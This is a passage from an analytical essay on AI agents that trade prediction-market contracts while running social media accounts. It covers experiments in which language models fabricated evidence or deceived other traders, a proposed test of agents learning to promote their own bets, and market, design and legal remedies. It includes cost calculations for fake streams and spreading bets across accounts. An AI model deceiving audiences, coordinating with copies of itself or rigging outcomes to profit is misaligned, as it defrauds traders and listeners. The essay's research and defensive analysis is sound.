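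Wei and colleagues found that false evidence, coercive language and ordinary logical argument were all associated with larger changes in belief. The reward did not distinguish between them, so training could strengthen whichever was easiest to find. The models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications, which suggests that some were mistakes rather than deliberate lies. The same model played the juror and counted the fabrications, so anything it overlooked would affect both results.

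### Writers paid for clicks

People respond more mildly to similar incentives. For *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, Serra-Garcia (2025) hired 149 freelance writers, who wrote 595 short summaries of research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. All could earn a $5 bonus. For some, it depended on whether a reader could answer questions about the research, for others on whether a reader chose to learn more, and for the rest on whether a reader expected the summary to be widely shared.

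The writers paid for clicks or sharing included fewer accurate facts about the research and added more material of their own, often to make the research seem relevant to the reader. They did not make more false statements. People who saw only these summaries scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on questions about the research. But they were more likely to click for details (24–25%, compared with 20% for the informative summaries), and those who clicked learned more. Overall, readers' knowledge fell slightly when writers were paid for sharing, but did not fall significantly when they were paid for clicks.

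Most readers did not click, and summaries that left things out could mislead them. For example, people who read summaries by writers paid for clicks were more likely to think that doctors officially recommended what the research suggested. El and Zou's disinformation check mostly looked for false statements, so it could miss misleading omissions.

Serra-Garcia also had GPT-3.5 write 360 summaries with different goals, and the results resembled those from the writers. GPT-3.5 received instructions but no training on the outcome, and each writer completed only one job. The models in the other two experiments learned from which messages had succeeded. Repeated selection may produce false claims that simply asking for attention does not, although the experiments also differed in their tasks and in how they defined a false claim.

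### Language models as market traders

None of these writers or models held a position that made money when people paid attention. Experiments with language models as traders have the opposite gap. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. On Polymarket, the same models lost only about 1% on average over four weeks. Newer models may trade better.

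Some of the Kalshi contracts were on streaming rankings, as in the song example. The agents met two of the conditions for learning to steer outcomes: they could hold a contract until it settled, and before each decision they saw their notes and a summary of earlier wins and losses. But they had no way to influence the outcomes, because they could only trade, search the web and write notes, and the software rejected any other tool call. Their positions were also too small to have much effect on prices.

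*Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which describes an agent trading on a live Polymarket account, argues that large-scale training on live markets is infeasible because every experiment costs real money and takes days to resolve. For now, lessons from live trading are therefore more likely to be recorded in an agent's notes than trained into its parameters. Very short contracts, such as the five-minute bets on Bitcoin, would give faster feedback, and simulated markets would avoid the cost.

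Other experiments use outcomes that nobody can change. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays recorded Kalshi trading on four events, including New York's temperature and an American football game. An agent based on a small OpenAI model lost 2.8%, while a simple trading rule gained 1.7%. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), copies of one model traded on questions with known answers. The copies made so many of the same mistakes that ten were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

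*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) comes closest to combining trading with persuasion. Three agents traded a contract after receiving private clues, which together determined whether it would pay. In some markets they could also post public comments, which could mislead the other traders about the clues but could not change whether the contract paid.

The agents generally wrote much less in public than in their private notes, which Galanis interprets as withholding information. Length is a crude measure of withholding, since most people's notes are also longer than their public remarks. More tellingly, a new group of agents became more deceptive about their clues after Galanis gave them a summary of earlier markets, even though nobody had changed their parameters. The markets did not become more accurate.

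The agents showed little sign of planning ahead. They revealed more in the third, sixth and ninth rounds, even in markets that lasted all nine, where they had no obvious reason to be more open in the third. Models with this weakness might struggle to run a promotion campaign over several days. But Galanis ran the main experiment in January 2026, and newer models may plan better.

Memory is easy to add to such experiments. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) gave ten GPT-5.2 traders the full history of their earlier interactions before each decision. But no published experiment with language-model traders appears to have given them a way to affect the outcome.

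### The missing experiment

The test proposed earlier for an agent like Truth Terminal could take place in a simulation that connects a prediction market to a music service with simulated listeners. Each run would still use contracts on a randomly chosen song. The agent would also have several social media accounts, and its only instruction would be to make the portfolio grow.

In half of the runs, the agent's posts would influence what listeners played. In the other half, the agent could still post, but the posts would have no effect on the charts. Researchers would first calculate, for each half,

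extra promotion = posts about the agent's song − average posts about each other song.

They would then subtract the result without influence from the result with it. An agent might praise a song simply because it had just bought contracts on the song and was primed to mention it. That praise would appear in both results, so the subtraction would remove it.

The researchers would measure this difference before training and again after many rounds of training each new version on the profitable runs of the last. A difference that appeared only after training would be good evidence for the loop. If the agent already promoted its song more than the others before training, the researchers would need to read its reasoning and vary its instructions to find out whether it had worked out the scheme for itself.

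Other versions could remove one condition at a time. Contracts might settle before a post had time to affect listeners, or the researchers might erase the agent's notes between trades. They could also replace the contracts with a reward for accurate forecasts. Under that reward, an agent that had learned to steer attention might promote the favourite or sabotage an outsider.

Most of the parts for this experiment already exist. El and Zou have released their simulated audiences, and Galanis's markets run entirely in software. The simulated listeners would be the weakest part, because language models may respond to promotion differently from people. Researchers could check this by showing the agent's posts to volunteers and recording which songs they played, much as El and Zou did with product descriptions.

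## Scoring rules and contracts that weaken the incentive

An agent is unlikely to learn to promote its own bets if doing so isn't profitable. Sponsors can change how they reward forecasters, exchanges can redesign their contracts, and developers can restrict what an agent holds or publishes. An agent that both posts and trades can evade most of these remedies, often because they work only if a forecaster influences events solely through its forecast, or if each trader has one account.

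### Payments that never reward failure

A company that pays its staff to predict whether a product will launch on time may give those who predict a delay a reason to cause one. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) study payment rules under which forecasters never gain by harming the principal, meaning whoever pays for the forecasts. They call such rules principal-aligned.

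The squared penalty is not principal-aligned, because sabotage that made failure certain would reduce an honest forecaster's penalty to zero. Now suppose the company charges the penalty in dollars but adds a $1 bonus if the launch succeeds. If q is the chance of success, an honest forecaster receives on average

q − q(1 − q) = q².

The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so an honest report still earns the most on average. But the average payment now rises with q, from nothing at 0% to 25 cents at 50% and $1 at 100%, so the forecaster would earn less on average by making the launch less likely to succeed.

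Such bonuses become expensive when there are many forecasters. A sponsor would normally save money with an automated market maker, which pays each trader only for improving on the previous forecast. If the forecast starts at 50%, the squared-error version costs the sponsor at most 25 cents in total, no matter how many people trade. But a trader who lowers the forecast from 50% to 30% gains 16 cents if the launch fails and loses 24 cents if it succeeds. The sponsor would have to offer that trader a 40-cent bonus for success to remove the financial interest in failure, and other traders who lower the forecast would need their own bonuses.

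Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism will in the worst case cost the sponsor roughly n times as much as one without this protection. They find a similar overpayment when the sponsor's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions.

These mathematical results concern a sponsor who wants the event to happen, and they don't help much with a song chart. Adding the bonus removes the reason to sabotage a song but increases the gain from faking its streams. A forecaster who raises the song's chance from 60% to 90% gains 45 cents on average with the bonus, compared with 15 cents under the penalty alone. A forecaster could also buy enough "no" contracts elsewhere to outweigh the bonus. An exchange cannot use this scoring rule for its own contracts, because for every trader who gains if the song wins, another gains if it loses.

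### Scoring forecasters against one another

Forecasters can also influence events by advising a decision-maker. Suppose an editor has one place left on a playlist and wants to fill it with a hit. Song A has a 50% chance of becoming a hit if the editor features it, and song B has a 25% chance. The editor asks a forecaster about both songs but can check only the forecast for the one they feature.

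An honest forecaster's average penalty would be 0.25 if the editor featured A and about 0.19 if the editor featured B. So the forecaster does better by claiming that A has only a 20% chance, which leads the editor to feature B. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) uses the same odds to explain a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a decision-maker advised by a single forecaster chooses the best option.

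Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and pay each one according to

score = average penalty of the other forecasters − own penalty.

The scores always add up to zero. If both forecasters are honest, each scores zero whichever song the editor picks, so neither has a reason to prefer the more predictable one.

The editor also needs a rule for disagreements. It works to believe the more favourable forecast for each song. If one forecaster falsely says that A has a 20% chance and the other honestly says 50%, the editor features A. The liar's average penalty is then 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar loses 0.09 to the other. A forecaster who exaggerates by saying that B has a 60% chance will get it featured, but will then lose about 0.12 to an honest rival who said 25%.

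Hudson proves that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the editor always chooses the best option. Only scoring rules of this zero-sum form can achieve this while treating all outcomes alike, so a developer is unlikely to arrive at one by accident. The editor must also describe the options in enough detail. If "feature song A" could mean either the top of the playlist or the bottom, a forecast could still influence where the song goes. More detail means more options, but the number of comparisons grows slowly. If each comparison rules out half of the remaining options, ten comparisons are enough for about a thousand options.

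Hudson tested the method on a small scale by training neural networks to advise a simulated user who had eight options, each with eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks learn from their influence on the user's choice. Networks trained without competition became very accurate about the options the user chose, but their forecasts for the other options got worse, and the user's results stopped improving. When each network competed against a copy of itself, both its overall accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned. It did so faster and more fully than training that ignored the network's influence, provided the competing forecasts differed slightly. Hudson suggests testing the method next in a more complex environment with real data.

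The proof depends on forecasters having the same information. Suppose song A has a 50% chance and song B has a 60% chance. Both forecasters know B's chance, but one has poor data and thinks A's is only 20%. The better-informed forecaster can't score above zero on B, so it may claim that A has a 61% chance. The editor then features A, the worse song, and the better-informed forecaster gains about 0.08 because its rival's error is larger. The small differences between competing forecasts in Hudson's experiments did not lead to this kind of dishonesty, but two companies' forecasters could differ much more.

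Collusion is another weakness. If both forecasters say that song A has a 20% chance, the editor features B and both score zero, as they would if both were honest. Either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth, which normally keeps them honest. But if one person owns both forecasters, one's gain is the other's loss, so even a small bet on B would make the lie profitable.

Secretly promoting a song also gives one forecaster better information than its rivals. Suppose two forecasters would both give a featured song a 50% chance of success, but one has forty accounts that can raise that chance to 90%. It promotes the song, forecasts 90%, and scores 0.16 on average against a rival that still forecasts 50%. It would gain the same amount from promoting the song if it were the only forecaster. Joint scoring therefore removes the reward for misleading the editor, but not the reward for secretly affecting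 the song's success.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody has read

A simpler way to stop a forecast from influencing its own score is to score it only if nobody reads it before the event is over. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed this for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. After the system writes a forecast, a random draw decides whether anyone may read it. If it is kept hidden, the developer scores it after the event. If people do read it, it has no effect on the system's reward. Armstrong called such a system a counterfactual oracle because it learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

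Suppose the draw seals one forecast in 20, and only the sealed forecasts are scored. Nobody reads them, so they can't affect the event, and the curve φ from earlier, which gives the event's chance after each possible forecast, is flat in these cases. A proper scoring rule then rewards the agent for reporting the probability it believes. Sealing also removes the reward for choosing whichever self-fulfilling forecast is easiest to get right, such as predicting a run on a bank.

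A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, which may differ from what will actually happen. In the earlier example, a student has a 50% chance of graduating without help and 70% with it. The oracle would forecast 50%, and the school could see that the student needs help. For someone who wants to know how many students will actually graduate, the same forecast would be 20 points too low. The system also learns more slowly, because only one answer in 20 is scored, and the people who rely on it must sometimes do without its answer. The method would not suit a prediction market, because traders need to see the price.

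An agent can still influence the result through its other messages when its forecast is sealed. If it uses its accounts to raise a song's chance from 50% to 90%, its average penalty in the sealed cases falls from 0.25 to 0.09. That gain of 0.16 counts only one time in 20, but a developer who multiplied the rare scores by 20 to speed up training would restore it in full. An agent that could find out which forecasts were sealed could save its posts for those songs. To prevent such promotion, the developer would have to stop the agent from posting about the subject until the result was known, at least whenever the forecast might be scored. Any contracts the agent held would still pay if the promotion worked.

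### Limiting the size of the bet

Exchanges can make a push unprofitable by limiting how many contracts each trader may hold. If a push costs c dollars and raises the event's chance from p to q, it pays for itself only if the trader holds more than

c/(q − p)

contracts. A safe limit has to be below this number for every push the trader might try. Suppose a song has a 20% chance of topping the chart, and the exchange estimates the effects of three possible campaigns:

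| Cost of the push | Song's chance afterwards | Gain per contract | Contracts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 24% | 4 cents | 15,000 |
| $2,400 | 50% | 30 cents | 8,000 |
| $6,000 | 80% | 60 cents | 10,000 |

The medium campaign matters most because it raises the probability most per dollar. The exchange might set the limit at 4,000 contracts, half the break-even number, in case its estimates are wrong. A trader at that limit would spend $2,400 on the medium campaign and gain $1,200 from it.

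The limit also restricts honest traders. If the contracts cost 20 cents, nobody can bet more than $800. Someone whose research showed that the song had a 30% chance could expect to make only $400, which may not pay for the research. Prices in a market with a tight limit may therefore be less informative.

Dutt and Harris (2005), in *Position limits for cash‐settled derivative contracts*, suggest limiting only the positions that traders carry into final settlement. A trader could hold more than 4,000 contracts earlier in the week but would have to sell the excess before the deadline. This would restrict honest traders less, but someone who promoted the song early could sell the extra contracts after the price rose. Dutt and Harris recommend limits for markets where surveillance is inadequate. They provide a model for setting them and found that most limits then in force did not fit it. That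 comparison doesn't show whether better limits would have reduced manipulation.

US guidance already follows a similar principle. For cash-settled contracts, the CFTC says that limits in the month of expiry should be "no greater than necessary to minimize the potential for manipulation". It considers limits unnecessary where the threat is very low, as with major currencies. Measuring the threat is hard. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2018) develops measures of how easily traders can manipulate cash-settled contracts. Zhang notes that the volume of these contracts is often much larger than the volume of trading that determines the settlement price. A chart contract can have the same imbalance, with millions of dollars depending on a few thousand streams.

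An agent could get around the limit by spreading its bets over several accounts. With ten accounts at the limit, it would hold 40,000 contracts, and the $6,000 push would produce an average profit of $18,000. The exchange therefore has to apply the limit to each person rather than each account. A new CFTC rule may help. It requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, with new reporting from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

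Even perfect identity checks would miss an agent that trades for ten unrelated customers. Each customer could stay within the limit while the agent promoted the song for all ten. If the developer trained the agent on its customers' total profit, the agent would have the same incentive as a single trader with 40,000 contracts. So a limit might need to cover all the accounts that one agent manages. It would also have to cover contracts on other exchanges and related bets, such as one on the same song finishing in the top five.

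An exchange would have to lower the limit if campaigns became cheaper. If AI reduced the cost of the medium push to $240, the push would break even at 800 contracts, and the limit would have to drop to 400 to keep the same safety margin.

### Longer and less predictable deadlines

A contract that settles on a week's streams is harder to manipulate than one that settles on a single day's. If a song trails the leader by 40,000 streams every day, a manipulator needs 40,000 fake streams to win a daily contract but 280,000 to win a weekly one. The fake streams also have to go undetected for longer. If Spotify had a 20% chance of detecting them each day, they would have an 80% chance of lasting one day and a 21% chance of lasting seven.

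On Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, late attempts to push the price largely stopped working after settlement changed to a 60-second average. Nobody has run the same comparison on a popularity contract. A longer averaging window also ties up traders' money, and it won't deter an agent that can keep a campaign going all week at little extra cost.

Dai and colleagues also mention choosing the closing time at random, limiting positions and taxing trades in the asset during the settlement window, but did not test them. A random closing time would suit a live ranking. If the exchange waited until the final day was over and then picked one of its hours at random, a one-hour burst would have only a 1 in 24 chance of falling in that hour. Like averaging, a random closing time would do little to protect a running total.

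### Counting people and waiting for corrections

An exchange could also settle the contract on the number of verified people who played a song instead of the number of plays. Suppose genuine fans play each song twice a day, so a gap of 40,000 streams represents 20,000 listeners. A manipulator could close the gap in streams with 10,000 fake accounts that each play the song four times, but would need 20,000 accounts to close the gap in listeners. If verifying each account by text message costs 30 cents, the manipulator would spend $6,000 instead of $3,000. A stricter identity check that cost $3 per account would raise the total to $60,000.

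Stricter checks would require the platform to collect more personal data, and people without the right documents would not count. Counting people instead of streams also gives less weight to fans who play a song all day, so it may not be what traders want to bet on. The exchange can't make this change by itself if the music service publishes only stream counts. The change would make fake plays more expensive, but an agent could still rent real people's accounts or persuade real people to listen, so covert promotion would still be rewarded.

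Delayed settlement gives the platform time to remove fake activity. In the earlier example of a trader with 50,000 contracts bought at 3 cents, the push became unprofitable once the chance of a correction exceeded 82%. If the platform has a 50% chance of finding the fake activity each day, the chance is 75% after two days and 87.5% after three, so the exchange would need to wait three days. Spotify corrected the "Earrings" chart in two days, but other platforms may take longer.

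Winners would have to wait for their money, and the exchange would need a cutoff date for corrections. It should also stop trading at the original deadline. Otherwise people could bet on the correction itself, which the platform's employees would know first.

Corrections also create a new way to cheat. A trader who has bet against the leading song could buy it obviously fake streams, or use an agent running forty easily detected accounts to generate them, and hope that the platform removes genuine streams too. This would fail if the platform removed only the fake streams, but it would work if the platform took suspicious songs off the chart altogether.

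### Contracts that are better left unlisted

For some contracts, no limit or deadline is enough. When the safe limit was 400 contracts at 20 cents each, nobody could bet more than $80. An exchange could hardly earn enough from such a market to pay for monitoring it, so it might as well refuse to list the contract.

The CFTC's Core Principle 3 already allows American exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, according to JD Supra. In September 2026, the agency's staff applied this rule to bets on what a person will say, whom they will deal with or which events they will attend. Exchanges must address the heightened risk of manipulation before they list such bets, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* that the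 staff presume these contracts are open to manipulation and expect exchanges to make a stronger case for listing them.

Contracts on music charts need similar caution, because one operator may be able to supply enough streams to decide the result. Before listing such a contract, an exchange could calculate how large a position would have to be for its winnings to cover the cost of those streams.

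Refusing to list a contract removes the incentive on that exchange, but the public loses the forecast. Traders may move to an exchange that offers the bet, and an agent can still profit from a token whose price rises with publicity. An exchange could often keep most of the forecast by listing a safer question on the same subject, such as a song's total streams for the month instead of whether it reaches first place on any day.

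### Separating the forecaster from the publisher

Developers can address the problem in the agent's design by giving forecasting and publishing to separate systems. One system would trade song contracts and have no social media accounts, while the other would write about music and have no access to the trades.

Using separate programs for trading and publishing is not enough if the developer trains both on a shared reward, such as the company's total profit. The publisher may at first praise songs at random, but some of its posts will help the trader's positions, and training will reinforce those posts. The publisher could learn, without seeing any trades, to promote the kinds of songs the trader usually buys. To prevent this, the developer would have to reward the publisher for something else, such as readers' assessments of its accuracy, and also keep the trader's notes out of the publisher's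 memory.

Copies of one model may coordinate even without shared messages or rewards. In the simulated political campaign, agents promoted one another before anyone told them who their teammates were. A publisher built on the same model as the trader might guess which songs the trader would buy. Polymarket's trades are also public, so keeping the two agents separate would require preventing the publisher from looking up the trader's wallet.

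Krueger and colleagues tested a related method that rotates models among separate environments. It mostly worked in two small tests but not on a simulated news site. The method separates a model's influence from its reward, rather than a trader from a publisher, so the news site result suggests only that separation may fail in a more complicated setting.

Separation also makes the product less useful. For example, a music publisher that can't see the forecasts can't tell readers which songs are likely to rise. A user could also undo the separation in a minute by copying the list of positions into the publisher's instructions. Separation therefore protects better against an agent that accidentally learns to promote its bets than against an owner who wants it to promote them.

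### Barring bets and keeping joint records

A less drastic rule would let one agent both trade and post, but not on the same subject. Before each trade, software would check whether the agent had recently posted about that subject. Before each post, it would check whether the agent held contracts on the subject. The agent could still trade on snowfall while writing about music.

Defining the subject is difficult. An agent that had bet against one song could promote its closest rival without mentioning the first. The rule would have to cover every song that could realistically change the result, which in a close race might be most of the top ten. A music agent then couldn't trade on the chart it knew best. An agent could also wait until the restriction expired, or post through an account that the software didn't monitor.

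Strangers sent GOAT tokens to Truth Terminal's public wallet, apparently because it was promoting GOAT. If an agent were barred from writing about anything it held, people could stop it from criticizing a token by sending it a few. The rule would need an exception for unsolicited gifts, which could perhaps be moved to a wallet that the agent could not control or profit from.

Companies restrict their employees' trading in much the same way, but they usually need to restrict only a small group. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* points out that far more people can influence some event contracts than can influence a company's share price. Anyone who can run enough accounts can influence a music chart, so an exchange couldn't list all of these people in advance. The agent's developer at least knows which accounts it has connected.

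Developers can also record trades and posts in one log, with the times, amounts, accounts and instructions. This makes it easier to prove that an agent promoted something to profit from its own trades, though it does not remove the incentive. Suppose promoting a song would bring an average profit of $23,500, and the penalty if investigators prove the scheme is $60,000. If separate records give them a 5% chance of proving it, the expected penalty is $3,000. If a joint log raises that chance to 40%, the expected penalty is $24,000 and the scheme no longer pays. These figures are assumptions, and the log helps only if somebody examines it and can collect the penalty.

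A developer could also use the log to check for unintended promotion, by comparing how often the agent praises songs it has bet on with how often it praises similar songs. This comparison needs many trades to be reliable, since an agent may have bet on a song because it already thought the song was good. Recording everything also exposes users' finances and private drafts, so access to the log would need limits.

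An owner who wants to hide the scheme can use one company's agent to trade and another's to post. Each company would have a complete log of its own agent, but neither could tell from its log that the posts helped the bets. The exchange might know the trader's legal name under the new CFTC rule, but it would still need the social network to identify who controlled the forty accounts.

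## Who is liable, and what regulators and platforms have done

A log showing that an agent promoted its own bets helps establish liability only if somebody broke a rule. In the United States, both the exchanges that list a contract and the traders who trade it have duties. The main rules were written with people in mind and do not mention AI agents.

### What an exchange may list

American exchanges usually list event contracts by certifying to the CFTC that the contracts comply with the law, without needing prior approval. The main safeguard is Core Principle 3, which requires contracts to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". An exchange can breach this requirement without intending harm.

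Advisory 26-08, the March 2026 staff guidance that warned about outcomes controlled by one person or a small group, also describes bets on the combined performance of many participants over a season as generally harder to manipulate, according to Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026). A bet on a song's monthly total is somewhat like a bet on a season total, while the one-day "Earrings" contract was closer to a bet on a single play. Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions on Prediction Markets* notes that the advisory created no new obligations and left exchanges as the "front-line regulators" of their own markets.

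In July, CFTC staff told exchanges to stop using one template to certify many possible contracts. Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* reports that such filings made it hard to tell whether an exchange had properly assessed the settlement method and data source. For popularity contracts, those details can determine whether cheating is profitable.

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a broader rule, which takes effect 60 days after official publication. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) describes a two-step public-interest review for contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful conduct. A contract falls into one of these categories only if something in that activity determines how the contract settles. Contracts on song charts would not normally qualify, so Core Principle 3 remains the main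 limit on them.

The June proposal for this rule included a test that fits song charts better. As quoted by PTG (2026), a group of trading firms, the test is whether outcomes are "unduly controllable by a narrow set of actors" or the terms "invite selective influence". To apply the first part to a chart, an exchange would have to count the people behind the accounts rather than the accounts.

### When promotion becomes fraud

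The most important rule for traders is the CFTC's Rule 180.1, in force since 2011. It prohibits intentionally or recklessly using a "manipulative device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" in connection with a swap, and the CFTC classifies event contracts as swaps.

In July 2026, the CFTC settled with George Santos in what Akin Gump describes as the agency's first enforcement action alleging manipulation in a prediction market. Kalshi also punished him. While Santos held contracts that would pay if he attended the State of the Union address, he posted on X about what he should wear. The price rose within hours, according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement*. He agreed to pay $35,000, about half of which was his profits, and accepted a three-year trading ban without admitting wrongdoing, according to Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another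 Event Contracts Case* (2026).

Those payments would deter a similar trader only if the chance of getting caught were above about 50%, because a trader who is caught gives up the profit and pays roughly the same amount again. If Santos also pays Kalshi's separate penalty of $71,356, that threshold falls to about 17%.

Santos could have decided the outcome himself, but the CFTC's case was about his misleading posts. In a 2015 case about Kraft's trading in wheat futures, a federal court held that Rule 180.1 covers only manipulation that involves fraud. Someone who buys contracts on a song and then praises it truthfully under their own name probably does not break the rule. The underlying statute also prevents the CFTC from making traders reveal most non-public information, as long as what they do say isn't misleading. Running forty accounts that pose as unconnected fans is much harder to defend,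 and fake streams misrepresent how many people listened.

A separate ban on price manipulation applies even without deception. But the CFTC generally has to prove that the trader specifically intended to create an artificial price, and it is unclear whether a price is artificial if it correctly predicts a chart the trader has rigged.

Exchanges can set stricter terms for their members. Kalshi bars members from trading any contract "where they have influence on the outcome of the underlying event", regardless of intent. Taken literally, this would stop every Spotify listener from betting on a Spotify chart, so a workable version needs a minimum level of influence. Another Kalshi rule covers activity that "has the effect of" manipulating the market in violation of the federal statute. Because that rule refers to the statute, a member could argue that it also requires intent, as the statute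 does.

### Undisclosed holdings and bought popularity

American securities law is stricter with advisers who hide their holdings. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a firm that bought shares shortly before recommending them in a newsletter with about 5,000 subscribers, then sold them at a profit after the price rose. The firm did this six times in 1960. The Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could obtain an order forcing the firm to disclose the practice without proving that the firm intended to harm its clients or that they had lost money.

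The same reasoning fits an agent that buys a song contract and then recommends the song, but the decision probably doesn't cover that case. It applies to investment advisers, and in 1985 the Court held that publishers of genuine, impersonal newsletters are not advisers under the same law. The law is also limited to advice about securities, and SEC staff said in February 2025 that typical memecoins, such as GOAT, are not securities.

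On 3 December 2026 the CFTC proposed its own restrictions on undisclosed promotion by influencers. Gayed describes the restrictions as part of a 226-page set of marketing rules. The proposal deals with how companies advertise prediction markets, so it may not apply to a trader who secretly promotes a song.

The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on fake reviews applies more directly because it also prohibits buying and selling "fake indicators of social media influence", including followers, views and plays generated by bots. The rule took effect in October 2024, and penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. The agency needs to prove only that the buyer or seller knew, or should have known, that the indicators were fake, which is easier than proving recklessness.

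However, the ban on buying applies when the indicators misrepresent the buyer's own influence or importance for a commercial purpose. A bettor who buys plays for a stranger's song is exaggerating the artist's popularity, not their own. The rule therefore applies more clearly to the company that sells the plays than to the bettor. It is also uncertain whether a Spotify stream count measures "social media influence."

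### What the owner told the agent

Suppose an agent holds 50,000 contracts on a song and promotes it from forty accounts that pose as ordinary fans. The owner's liability depends largely on what the owner told the agent to do.

If the owner wrote "promote everything we hold and don't mention our bets", the use of AI makes little difference, because the owner intended the deception and used software to carry it out. The instruction would be strong evidence of that intent. The owner might argue that the accounts deceived listeners, not traders, and so had no connection with the contracts. That would be hard to believe if the owner had bought the contracts first and had no other way to profit. Prosecutors could also charge wire fraud, as they did with Michael Smith's streaming scheme.

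If the owner connected the trading and social media accounts but wrote only "make this portfolio grow", and the agent came up with the promotion by itself, the CFTC would have to prove that the owner was reckless. When it adopted Rule 180.1, the agency described recklessness as such a departure from ordinary care that it is "very difficult to believe the actor was not aware" of what they were doing. An owner who saw the posts and let them continue might be reckless by this standard, but one who never checked might not be, which gives owners a reason to avoid checking.

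A company would find it harder to avoid liability if it had used a human employee. The Commodity Exchange Act treats what an employee does within the scope of the job as the employer's own act, even if the employer knew nothing about it. If an employee received the same instruction and decided to hire bots, the employee's intent to deceive could make the company liable. An AI agent is not a person in law, so there may be no one whose intent can be attributed to the company.

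Assigning blame is even harder if nobody meant the posting and trading to interact. A music blog might use one agent both to write posts and to invest the blog's spare cash, partly in event contracts. The agent finds in its notes that posts published before a contract's deadline were often followed by profits, and it starts to praise the songs it has bet on. If the posts are accurate and appear under the blog's name, there may be no fraud.

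The agent's developer might be more at fault than the blog, especially if tests revealed this behaviour and the developer sold the product without a warning. But the developer made no trade, and liability for helping someone else's violation generally requires knowledge of it. Traders who lost money could try to sue for negligence, though American courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial.

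### Who should pay

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) proposes a sliding scale to close these gaps. Courts would apply the usual intent test when people supervise an AI system or can see how it makes decisions, and relax the test when the system is opaque and operates by itself. Owners could no longer gain a legal advantage by leaving an agent unsupervised, but courts would have to decide how much supervision is enough.

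*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes judging AI systems by objective standards of behaviour and holding the people and companies behind them responsible. A court could compare the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable person who had the same accounts and contracts, without having to determine the model's intent. Secret promotion from forty accounts would fail that comparison, whether a person or the agent devised it. The music blog's posts are harder to judge because a critic may sincerely like a song and also bet on it, though a reasonable critic would probably disclose the bet.

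Congress could also extend the Commodity Exchange Act's rule on employees to software. Owners would then be liable for whatever their agents did in the course of a task, and might think harder before connecting both kinds of account. But an owner might have to pay for a flaw that only the developer could have found. Making developers liable for everything would be unfair to them, since a developer can't see contracts that an owner holds through another company.

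A milder approach would be to confiscate the profits without proof of fault and fine only intentional or reckless conduct. The music blog would lose its gains but pay nothing more. Confiscation alone wouldn't deter deliberate schemes, because if investigators catch one in ten, manipulators still keep 90% of the profit on average. It would also be hard to work out how much of the profit came from the posts.

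### Where European law differs

The European Union's rules would matter most for tokens. Under its regulation on crypto-assets, which has applied in full since December 2024, buying a token, praising it in the media and profiting from the effect on its price can count as manipulation if the conflict of interest isn't properly disclosed, even if the praise is true. This rule fits an agent that promotes a token in its own wallet better than the American fraud rules do, but it applies only if the token trades on a European platform or someone has applied to have it traded on one.

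The EU has a similar provision for shares and other financial instruments, but a contract on a song chart may not count as a financial instrument. Some countries, including France, have treated Polymarket as gambling instead.

From August 2026, the EU's AI Act is due to require developers to design AI systems so that people interacting with them know they are dealing with AI. An openly automated account could still hide a bet on the attention it attracts, and disclosure to readers would not stop bots from inflating play counts.

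### What companies changed

After the "Earrings" episode, Spotify asked Kalshi and Polymarket to remove its logo and make clear that it had no formal partnership with them, according to Complete Music Update. This might stop customers from assuming that Spotify vouches for the bets, but the exchanges can still use its public charts to settle contracts. Without a partnership, they may also have no agreed way to learn that Spotify doubts a figure before they pay the winners.

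Spotify says it does not pay royalties on manipulated streams. That removes the reward for a scheme like Smith's, but not for a bettor, whose winnings come from other traders. Since 2024, Spotify has also charged labels and distributors for tracks with flagrant artificial streaming, so a bettor could profit from manipulating a song's streams while its label is charged for them. Complete Music Update says artists may also unknowingly benefit from such manipulation and then face the sanctions.

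Kalshi's own checks worked better in the Santos case. Foley & Lardner report that Kalshi identified the trades, investigated them and referred them to the CFTC. But a politician who bets on his own attendance is easier to recognise than a stranger who bets on a song and buys streams elsewhere, because the stranger looks like any other customer. Polymarket avoided this problem in its Bitcoin bets by switching to an average price, a change that Dai and colleagues studied. The switch weakened late attempts to move the price, regardless of who made them.

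Social networks can also act without proving intent. X cut off apps that paid people to post, and its rules for automated accounts prohibit automated likes and near-identical posts from several accounts. An agent that writes forty different posts can avoid the ban on duplicates, so the network would need other evidence that the accounts are connected. Closing them would still leave the agent's bet in place.

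### Banning contracts or keeping them under supervision

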